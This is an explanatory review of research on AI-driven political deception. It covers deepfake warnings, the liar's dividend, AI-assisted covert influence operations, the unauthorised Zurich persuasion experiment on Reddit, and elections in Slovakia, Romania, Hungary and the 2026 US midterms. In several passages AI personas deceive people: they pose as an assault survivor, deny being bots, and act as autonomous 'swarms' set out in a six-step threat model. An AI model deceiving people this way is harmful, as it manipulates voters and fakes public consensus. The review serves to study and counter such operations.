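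Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a larger pair of experiments, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. They gave 2,500 people in Britain a report of a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. Even those who had read a warning thought the politician was more likely to be guilty than people who saw no video did. In the second experiment, the researchers described the witness to some participants as a respected doctor and to others as a publicity-seeker with convictions for fraud. The warning and the attack on her character together removed only about half of the video's effect.

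Some of that remaining influence may be reasonable, because the warning said only that the content was "likely to be false", and a careful person could still suspect the politician a little. The story was also fictional, as in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, so this study has the same main weakness despite its larger sample.

### Why a known fake can still have an effect

Psychologists have long known that people go on using information after learning that it is false, a pattern called the continued influence effect. One explanation is that people dislike gaps in their mental account of an event. If the witness's accusation is false, nobody knows who was driving the car, so people fall back on the only suspect they have. Spearing and colleagues think this may explain their results, but they did not test it. A study could test it by telling half the participants that the police had found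 another driver and checking whether their suspicion of the politician disappears.

That explanation fits a hit-and-run better than it fits the Pelosi video, which left nothing unexplained. The video may have given viewers a bad feeling about Pelosi that outlasted the correction. This would explain why fact-checks reduced belief in the video without restoring her reputation, and why the damage faded within days. But the same pattern could arise if many viewers were only fairly sure that the video was fake and still held it against her a little.

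Repetition is another possible mechanism, because people tend to find a claim more believable when they have heard it before. Hameleers and colleagues tested this by showing some participants the video twice. The repeat viewing did not make it more believable, so repetition must have lowered Americans' opinion of Pelosi in some other way.

### Doubting genuine footage

Warnings about deepfakes can also make people doubt real evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, some participants read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. It did not make them more likely to say that the video was fake, but the average guilt rating for the genuine confession fell from 2.18 to 1.49. The reminder therefore helped a man whom real evidence incriminated. The researchers recommend against using such general warnings.

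Party loyalty also affects which footage people doubt. In their experiment, Barari and colleagues included a genuine recording of Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president about a deal after the election. Half of Republicans believed it was authentic, compared with 20% of Democrats. For another clip, in which Trump urged Americans to take precautions against COVID-19, 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats believed it was authentic. Partisans rejected unwelcome news long before deepfakes existed. Deepfakes may give them a new excuse, but this experiment can't show whether they now reject such news more often.

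A politician can benefit from such doubts by claiming that a genuine recording is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants watched a video or read a transcript of a real incident in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a false denial. The researchers wrote one version to stress that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another to accuse the politician's opponents of a smear.

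When people had only read about the incident, both denials raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The researchers had expected the attack on opponents to work mainly on the politician's own party. It did work best there, but it also won over some supporters of the other party, so partisan loyalty is only part of the explanation.

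The same denials mostly failed when people had watched the video. The one exception was the accusation of a smear in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. Video may be harder to deny, but the wording of the denials also differed. The politician only had to say that the story was false after a transcript, but had to claim that a video was a deepfake, which implies that somebody put effort into making one.

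Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that falsely calling a real video a deepfake can help the politician in it. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words in a speech, and asked them to imagine seeing it online with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability more than a point higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology.

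| Form of the scandal | Lie compared with | Benefit of the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript (Schiff and colleagues) | Saying nothing | 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations |
| Transcript (Schiff and colleagues) | An apology | 0.10 standard deviations |
| Video, 2021 (Schiff and colleagues) | Saying nothing | No clear benefit |
| Video, 2022 (Schiff and colleagues) | Saying nothing | 0.14 standard deviations for blaming opponents, no clear benefit for stressing uncertainty |
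| Video, 2024 (Grohmann and colleagues) | An apology | 1.1 to 1.4 points on a seven-point scale |

The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because Schiff and colleagues compared lying about a video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. Apologising for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, so the apology may have caused much of the damage. A group in which the politician stayed silent would have settled the question, but the German experiment didn't include one. Its participants were also mostly students judging foreign politicians they didn't know, whereas about half of the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to viewers.

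Grohmann and colleagues also tested whether the lie worked by making people think the video was fake. People who read the false claim were more likely to suspect manipulation, and those who did rated the politician more highly. But this suspicion accounted for only about a sixth of the lie's benefit. The rest must have come from something else, such as the damage done by confessing.

For one of the two politicians, participants were, on average, undecided about whether genuine footage was real, even after the politician had acknowledged it and apologized. If people are already this unsure, video may no longer protect against false denials as well as it did in 2021, though a small German sample is weak evidence about American voters.

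With one exception, neither the American nor the German researchers found that a false claim reduced trust in the media. They compared it mainly with silence in most of the American experiments and with an apology in the German one. The exception was an American experiment in which people who read the false claim trusted the media slightly less than people who read an apology, perhaps because an apology raises trust by confirming that the reporting was right. In the other American experiments, only 23% to 33% of people who had read no denial said they trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. Each participant also read only one or two such claims, so the experiments can't show what happens when politicians make them for years.

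## What does AI add to covert propaganda networks?

AI makes propaganda much cheaper to produce, but it has done less to help propagandists reach people and win their trust. Companies have exposed AI-assisted influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Most of these operations had small audiences. Some of the more successful ones got their stories into real news outlets.

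### What gets cheaper

Before language models, producing propaganda in large volumes required many staff. During the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had about 400 people producing almost 1,000 posts, memes and comments a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. One person with a language model could now generate as much text in a day. The agency's material reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, but that doesn't mean it influenced them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, point out that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the agency's content there, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

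Operators now give AI many of the jobs that those employees did. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media posts, write code for logging in and managing interactions on several platforms, and polish reports on their own work. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at the detection firm Alethea says lower costs are letting many more firms sell such services.

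Gaining an audience is harder to automate, because a new account has no followers and a new website has no readers. According to KQED, Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI increases output and improves translation but doesn't solve the problem of distribution. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that the popularity of the accounts posting the material did more to increase engagement than the use of AI did.

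### AI-written against real propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of AI-written propaganda, run in December 2021 with GPT-3, a model that is now obsolete. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Russia or Iran. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main claim, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate, and had it write three new versions. One of the claims was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US-Mexico border wall.

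The researchers then surveyed 8,221 Americans. Each person read articles on two of the subjects and, for comparison, gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything about them.

| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all versions | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without those that missed the point | 45.6% |
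| GPT-3's articles, from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| Better-written prompt, best of three versions | 52.7% |

With very little help, GPT-3 did almost as well as the propagandists. After the researchers removed the two of its 18 articles that failed to make the intended claim, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The last row is less impressive than it looks because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to pick the best version on each subject. A propagandist wouldn't have those results in advance, and some of those versions probably did well by luck.

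As in the chatbot experiments, people gave their opinions immediately after reading, so the 19-point rise is a poor guide to the effect the same article would have on an obscure website. The comparison between AI and human writers is more useful, although the human standard wasn't high, since only 38.7% of readers found the real propaganda trustworthy.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a real Russian operation that switched to AI. Part of the operation, DC Weekly, posed as an American news site with invented journalists. Its everyday articles made it look genuine, so that it could also publish fabricated stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated a false story that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

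Until 20 September 2023, the site copied its articles almost word for word, mainly from the Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state outlet RT. After that it used GPT-3 to rewrite them. The researchers know this because the site sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively, as instructed. Other notes contained importance scores for the source articles, which suggests that AI was also helping to choose the stories.

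The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period, before output dropped in the two months preceding the switch. The articles also covered more varied topics, with more about guns and crime. The site no longer had to copy from outlets that already wrote with the slant it wanted, because it could use AI to add the cynicism to mainstream reports.

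Wack and colleagues tested 20 of the site's articles about the war in Ukraine on 880 Americans to see whether quality had declined. The ten from before the switch and the ten from after it were about equally persuasive, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

The operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as the number of staff, so AI may not explain the whole increase. The study also didn't measure how many people read the extra articles. Cheap content may matter more for helping operators replace sites that have been exposed. After the BBC revealed in December 2023 who was behind DC Weekly, similar sites posing as news outlets in other American cities appeared within months.

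Persuasion may also be the wrong measure of success. Two of the same researchers, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, have since tracked how false stories about Zelensky spread from Storm-1516, a Russian campaign, through social media and into Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce that research in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* by explaining that Russian operations now mostly aim to influence what people discuss, and rarely to change what they believe.

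### Simulating a crowd

*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that propagandists often post one message from many accounts because people are more likely to believe a message they see repeatedly. Identical posts are easy to detect, but AI can word each one differently.

Schroeder and colleagues think that AI could go further and imitate public agreement. They describe a "malicious AI swarm" as a group of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, work towards a shared goal with little human supervision, and adapt to the responses they get. Their argument runs as follows:

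1. An operator creates many personas, perhaps thousands, each with its own history and way of writing.
2. The personas join separate online communities and learn what each one cares about.
3. They make the same point in each community's own terms, and like posts that support it.
4. Members see apparently unconnected people agreeing, and conclude that most people hold this view.
5. Members move towards the supposed majority, because people's opinions depend more on what their peers think than on evidence. Some repeat the view themselves.
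6. The agents record which messages worked and adjust the next ones.

These networks deceive people mainly by making their accounts look independent of one another. When ten strangers separately reach the same conclusion, their agreement is some evidence for it, but ten accounts run by one program provide no more evidence than a single opinion.

Investigators have seen the early steps on a small scale. In 2025 Anthropic exposed a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X, according to Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*. The personas interacted with thousands of real accounts on behalf of clients with political interests in Europe, Iran, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Software Plaza reported that the system recorded each persona's activity and political views, and that the personas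 often joked when accused of being bots. In ordinary social media data, *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) found increasing amounts of AI-generated and coordinated posting about the 2024 American election, although automatic detectors can mistake human writing for AI.

The evidence for the later steps is much weaker. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional on how platforms rank, moderate and pay for content. Most depends on the fifth step, in which a fake majority has to change real opinions. The Internet Research Agency's operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions. Schroeder and colleagues reply that relying on human staff limited how fast that operation could work and learn, and that AI removes those limits. That is a reason to expect more activity, but it doesn't show that the activity would persuade anyone. They also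 suggest that some operators may welcome being caught, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may start to doubt the real ones.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI personas on r/changemyview without telling its members. Users of this Reddit forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and that the team reviewed the AI's comments before posting them. The team posted 1,783 comments. On some accounts, the AI falsely claimed to be a Black man or a survivor of sexual assault.

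The forum's users can give an award to a comment that changes their mind. By that measure, the researchers' draft found AI comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones, Live Science reported. Comments tailored to the user's characteristics had the highest success rate, 18%, according to The Decoder.

These figures probably overstate how persuasive AI personas could be elsewhere, because people go to r/changemyview to have their views challenged and are likely to be easier to persuade than most. The invented identities may also have earned some of the awards. If someone who says they have survived an assault argues about how courts treat victims, readers have a reason to defer to them however good the argument is.

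The researchers told the forum's moderators only after they had finished collecting data. The moderators objected that users hadn't consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI, and that the bots had impersonated people. They also saw no need for the deception, telling Retraction Watch that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

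Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and considered legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university began an investigation. It said the researchers had chosen not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), but they made that choice after the public complaints.

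The experiment also showed how hard it can be to keep fake accounts running. Administrata reported that Reddit's spam filters eventually hid 21 of the team's 34 accounts from other users, though readers apparently didn't notice that AI had written the comments.

### How far real operations have reached

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, to rate the influence operations it finds. Category 1 means an operation stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading. None of the first five operations the company reported scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

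Later operations have varied more. One ran a channel called Newstop Africa with an AI newsreader. By August 2025, its YouTube videos had averaged about 5,100 views, and OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had re-shared them or that news outlets had cited them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, which published an index that flattered Russia. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the index, and most got few views. Related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 3. The operators had little need of AI for the institute's website, since 34 of the 36 articles that investigators checked were copies of other people's work.

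In October 2026 OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one event, a Polish outlet published an article about it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

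AI probably contributed little to that reach. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and sometimes claimed credit for events they hadn't caused. They also ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of its published work was original research by local employees who didn't know Russians ran the centre, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

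AI was more useful to the Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed on the same day. Its operators invented seven authors, used ChatGPT to pitch and polish their articles, and got almost 100 published, mostly by small outlets. Linvill told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. OpenAI also found that campaigns placing stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than campaigns using fake social media accounts. Fluent writing can therefore help a campaign reach people if it persuades editors with existing audiences to publish the campaign's articles.

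Anthropic has found state propagandists using its models too. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used it to produce articles. DiResta thinks it is still uncertain whether such campaigns change public opinion.

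Company reports are an incomplete guide to how much AI propaganda exists. Each company sees only how people use its own models, so it would miss propagandists who run an open model on their own computers. The published cases also aren't a random sample. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel. Clumsy operations may also be easier to catch, which would make AI propaganda look less effective than it is.

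### Thirty-four TikTok accounts

A TikTok campaign before Hungary's April 2026 election reached a much larger audience than most of these operations. *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán* (Lee and Roache, 2026) reports that NewsGuard found 34 anonymous accounts posting AI videos against Péter Magyar, the main challenger to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. The accounts posted hundreds of videos, which had about 10 million views in total. Twenty-two of the accounts were created within two days in January, which suggests coordination, but NewsGuard couldn't trace who was responsible.

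Some of the videos were plainly fictional, with talking animals or a fake Johnny Depp complaining about energy prices. Others imitated the news. Six of them used an AI newsreader and had 385,000 views in total. In one, the newsreader warned viewers that the following footage might be disturbing. The clips were real, but they only showed Magyar looking mildly irritated by technical problems. An invented behavioural scientist then said such behaviour was often a sign of suppressed aggression.

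TikTok shows people videos from accounts they don't follow, which may be why new accounts did so well there. The 10 million views may have come from fewer than 10 million voters, because one person can account for many views, some viewers may have lived abroad, and operators can buy views. The six news videos received only 5,400 likes, or about one for every 70 views.

TikTok confirmed that the accounts belonged to a covert influence operation and banned them. The company said it had disrupted the same operation once before.

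## Has AI deception changed the result of an election?

Nobody has shown that AI deception changed who won an election, though in a very close race it would be hard to rule out. In most of the well-known cases, the margin was too large, the fake reached too few people, or the manipulation had little to do with AI.

### What it would take

To change a result, a fake has to reach enough voters and change enough of their votes to overturn the margin. In a two-candidate race, a voter who switches sides moves the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. A voter who stays home instead of voting moves it by one.

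The share of viewers who switch is the hardest number to estimate. Nobody has measured it for a deepfake in a real election, so the table uses three figures for the campaign video about college tuition described earlier. The first is the video's lasting effect in a survey (5 percentage points). The other two are the median and lowest expert estimates of the effect that would remain outside a survey (0.7 and 0.05 points). For each figure, the table shows the largest margin that a fake could overturn.

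| Viewers who switch sides | If 10% of voters see the fake | If 40% of voters see it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 100 votes (0.01 points) | 400 votes (0.04 points) |
| 0.7% | 1,400 votes (0.14 points) | 5,600 votes (0.56 points) |
| 5% | 10,000 votes (1 point) | 40,000 votes (4 points) |

On the middle assumption, a fake that four in ten voters saw could overturn a lead of about half a point. Few national elections are that close, but some local ones are. The calculation assumes that nobody rebuts the fake and that it doesn't turn anyone against the side that made it. Votes for candidates are also harder to change than opinions about tuition. But a shocking fabrication might do more damage than an ordinary campaign video, so the bottom row isn't absurd.

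Field experiments on advertising point towards the upper rows. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes one that showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. In another, researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. This made no detectable difference to their turnout or their views of the candidates.

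Arithmetic like this can only show that a fake could have mattered, not that it did.

### Slovakia, 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording spread on social media in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Both immediately said it was fake. The country was in its pre-election silence, which restricts campaigning and news coverage, so their denials were less likely to reach people who had heard the recording. Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, won with 22.9% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18.0%.

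The case became a standard example of a deepfake swinging an election. Krekó, Demény and colleagues write more cautiously in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that audio deepfakes "might have had an impact" in moving voters to Smer. To turn a tie into a five-point gap, 2.5% of all voters would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. If 40% of voters heard the recording, which seems generous, that is more than 6% of those who heard it. A liberal voter disgusted by vote-buying seems more likely to stay at home or choose another liberal party than to vote for Smer. In that case, the recording would have had to put off about twice as many people.

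Exit polls taken after the recording had spread wrongly put Progressive Slovakia in first place, so pollsters were evidently missing Smer voters. This error could also explain why the last pre-election polls were closer than the result, a gap often cited by people who blame the recording, even if no voters changed their minds late.

Fico needed coalition partners, and one of them, the Slovak National Party, entered parliament with 5.6% of the vote, just above the 5% threshold. A shift much smaller than the winning margin could therefore have changed who governed, although there is no evidence that the recording helped that party.

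### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, up to 20,000 voters received a phone call in an imitation of Joe Biden's voice, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The call told Democrats to save their vote for November, implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. Biden wasn't on the ballot, but his supporters wrote his name in and he won by more than 50,000 votes. He would still have won even if every recipient had been a supporter who stayed home because of the call.

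The call may still have kept some people from voting. This is a rare case that researchers could test properly, because the caller used a list of phone numbers and the state records who votes. They could compare turnout among people on the list with turnout among similar people who weren't.

Days later, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, admitted commissioning the call and said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. The commission fined him $6 million, and the phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of every criminal charge, including voter suppression. He had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party hadn't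 approved it.

### Romania's annulled vote

Romania's Constitutional Court overturned an election result, but AI was a small part of the case. In the first round of the presidential election in November 2024, the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu came first with 23% of the vote, though most polls had put him below 10%. The court annulled the election two days before the run-off. In its ruling, the court mentioned the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but the intelligence documents behind the case mostly described older methods: co-ordinated TikTok accounts, influencers who promoted him without disclosing that they were paid, and campaign money he hadn't declared.

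Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-place candidate, who missed the run-off. If the promotion on TikTok won him that many votes, it changed the result. But anger with the governing parties could equally have won him those votes. Romanian journalists later reported that one of those parties had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping him. The deception, which hid who was paying and how many supporters were real, also didn't require AI.

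In the same election, a very small effect could have changed who took second place and, with it, the other place in the run-off. The margin was about 2,700 votes out of more than nine million, or 0.03 percentage points. Even in the most pessimistic row of the table, a fake seen by 40% of voters has a slightly larger effect than that. When Romania held the election again in May 2025, the authorities barred Georgescu from standing, and Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won.

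### Counting fakes in Canada

We know about the famous cases only because someone noticed them. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, instead collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote and ran each image through an AI detector, which flagged 5.9% of the images. The researchers call all of these deepfakes, but they include any AI-generated image, even an altered logo, and about half were harmless or unrelated to politics.

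The detector missed 22% of the AI images in a test and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real ones. Correcting for both errors gives a true share of AI images of about 6.6%, so the detector's mistakes don't change the estimate much.

The AI images received only 0.5% of all views on X in the sample, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%. Most accounts that posted many AI images had few followers. Realistic imitations of news photographs were uncommon but drew more views than most other political fakes. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that a few credible fabrications are more dangerous than many crude ones.

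They also report that 9.2% of the images from right-leaning accounts were AI-generated, compared with 3.9% from left-leaning ones. Much of this difference arises because most of the left-leaning accounts' images were on Bluesky, where AI images were rare among both groups. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%.

The study covered only still images over six days, so it missed video, private messages and anything that circulated earlier in the campaign. Within those limits, it is good evidence that harmful AI images reached too few people on X to decide a national election.

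### A false withdrawal in Ireland

A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake imitating a television news bulletin showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was pulling out. Krekó and colleagues say it spread widely and caused significant confusion. Connolly won with 63% of the vote.

She was so far ahead that the video was never likely to stop her winning the presidency, but the method is worrying. A fake withdrawal only has to convince a candidate's supporters that voting for her is pointless, while a fake scandal has to change what they think of her. A fake withdrawal could therefore work even on people whose opinions no argument would change, if it appears too late for them to hear the correction. In a council election with a few thousand voters and no local newspaper, there might be no correction at all.

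### Hungary, April 2026

Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, used AI in its campaign more than any party in the European Union had before, according to Krekó and colleagues. It published AI-generated scenes of war and videos showing the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, as a puppet of Ukraine's president and the head of the European Commission. Pro-government media circulated an AI-written "programme" for Magyar's party, Tisza, that promised a tax on pets. A tabloid newspaper repeating these promises went to every household despite a court ruling. Platforms removed the party's AI ads for breaking their ban on political advertising, but the advertisers relaunched them.

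In late March, the research institute Political Capital telephoned a representative sample of 1,000 adults, and 73% said they had come across AI-generated content on social media. Among people who had encountered deepfake videos, 52% had been unsure whether a video was real, and 37% had at some point believed one that was fake. The 37% can't include people who were fooled and never found out, and the question didn't cover whether believing a fake had affected anyone's vote.

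Fidesz lost the election, and Krekó and colleagues suggest several reasons why its AI campaign did not prevent this. Ninety percent of voters called the method entirely unacceptable in politics. Magyar was more trusted than the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, and talked about hospitals, schools and corruption while Fidesz talked about war. Independent media had built large audiences, and campaigners warned people in advance what sort of fakes to expect.

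These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them. People can disapprove of a technique and still respond to it, as they do with attack advertising. Fidesz, the governing party, used AI heavily and still lost, but it might have done better or worse without it.

### The American midterms

American campaigns hardly used AI in their advertising before 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found at least $19.7 million in spending on AI ads by late May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). The total then grew quickly.

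| Count | AI ads found | Spending | From Republicans and their allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | about $20 million | – |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% of ads |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | about 80% |
| After the election | – | $187 million | 90% of ads |

The September figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) and *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) report the group's October count. The last row is an estimate by the fact-checking organisation Poynter, summarised in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), and may not be strictly comparable with the others.

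Deck adds that $187 million is more than 3,000 times what campaigns spent on AI ads in the 2024 cycle. That implies they spent about $60,000 in 2024, so the multiple is large mainly because the starting point was so low. The $187 million was also a small part of campaign spending. Advertisers spent about $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026).

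In September, 69% of AI ads, accounting for 78% of the spending, didn't disclose their use of AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that by October more than 70% of AI videos had no disclosure. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers found ads by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and looking for AI visuals, so they were most likely to miss subtle ads with no label. There is no federal disclosure requirement, and *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes the lack of disclosure to a patchwork of state laws.

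An unlabelled AI ad isn't necessarily deceptive, though. Amos describes ads showing Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, as a gladiator. Nobody would mistake either for news footage. In Ohio, a Republican group's ad showed a lifelike Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, lingering at the end of a birthday party and stabbing at the leftover cake. Shuham (2026), in *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*, reports that the ad impressed even experienced observers. Its message was that Brown wouldn't leave politics, which viewers could understand without believing the party had happened. Spending on AI ads is therefore a poor measure of spending on deception.

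Pratt and Hilton both lost, and Republicans did badly overall. NPR's review of the election, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. The headline may well be right, but the losses don't prove it, because a party can lose for other reasons even when its advertising works. The ads may also have put some voters off. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that Democrats mostly avoided AI and presented their opponents' ads as a sign that Republicans couldn't be trusted.

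### Talarico and Massie

James Talarico, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in Texas, was one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes. A group called Citizens for Sanity released six AI ads mocking him within a few days. In one, according to PolitiFact, a lifelike Talarico calls Jesus "a radical feminist". In another, he sings about changing children's gender to the tune of "My Favorite Things". The Bulwark reported that the group said it was spending at least $100,000 to promote that ad. That amount would buy two million views at the five cents a view that researchers paid in the YouTube test described earlier.

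A Republican committee made a more realistic fake, in which Talarico seemed to read out his own old tweets. The video carried a label in small, faint type, which Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told KEYT he had missed on first viewing. Farid thought the video could reasonably count as deceptive even if the tweets were real, because hearing a candidate say the words has a different effect from reading them. This is close to misleading people with the truth, since Talarico never gave the reading shown in the video, even though the words may have been his.

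Talarico won. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky who had often defied Donald Trump, was also the subject of a deepfake ad, and he lost his primary in May 2026. Taken alone, Talarico's win might suggest that deepfakes don't work or even backfire, and Massie's loss that they end careers.

Nobody could isolate the effect of a few AI videos on the final vote in either race, because too much else happened. Trump had endorsed Massie's opponent, Ed Gallrein, which matters a great deal in a Republican primary. Deepfake ads also attacked Gallrein, according to sources listed by PolitiFact, so both the winner and the loser had been targets. In Texas, Talarico's opponent was Ken Paxton, who had been indicted for securities fraud but not convicted. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Talarico and his allies had spent nearly $30 million on advertising since the May run-off,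 while groups supporting Paxton had spent less than $3 million. The spending then surged, mostly from outside groups, to more than $112 million in under three weeks.

An AI-generated video probably didn't decide Indonesia's 2024 presidential election, though it would be easy to give it credit for the victory. Before the vote, the party Golkar published a video in which Suharto, the dictator who had died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. NPR (2024) notes that Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, soon became president. He won by more than 30 points.

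### The case against panic

Simon and Altay argue that people have greatly overestimated AI's effect on elections. Before 2024, commentators predicted a wave of deepfakes that would overwhelm voters, but it didn't come. The Alan Turing Institute also found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results, according to Tech Policy Press.

Simon and Altay think this was predictable. AI increases the supply of misinformation, but the internet already contained far more than anyone could read. Demand limits misinformation's influence, and most false content reaches a small group who go looking for it. Better quality doesn't help much, because a misleading caption on a real photograph already satisfies someone who wants to believe the story. AI also can't supply a trusted source, and a blurry phone video from the BBC will convince more people than a flawless one from a stranger.

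Much of the evidence supports them. The Canadian fakes had small audiences, most covert propaganda networks have struggled to reach people, and tailoring messages to individuals makes them only slightly more persuasive. But some of their argument is out of date. They wrote in 2025 that AI wasn't necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, and newer chatbots have since proved more persuasive than a campaign video when an experiment compared the two. They also assumed that trusted sources had too much to lose by publishing fakes. In Hungary and the United States, a governing party, friendly news outlets and official party committees published AI material in 2026, and all of them already had audiences that trusted them.

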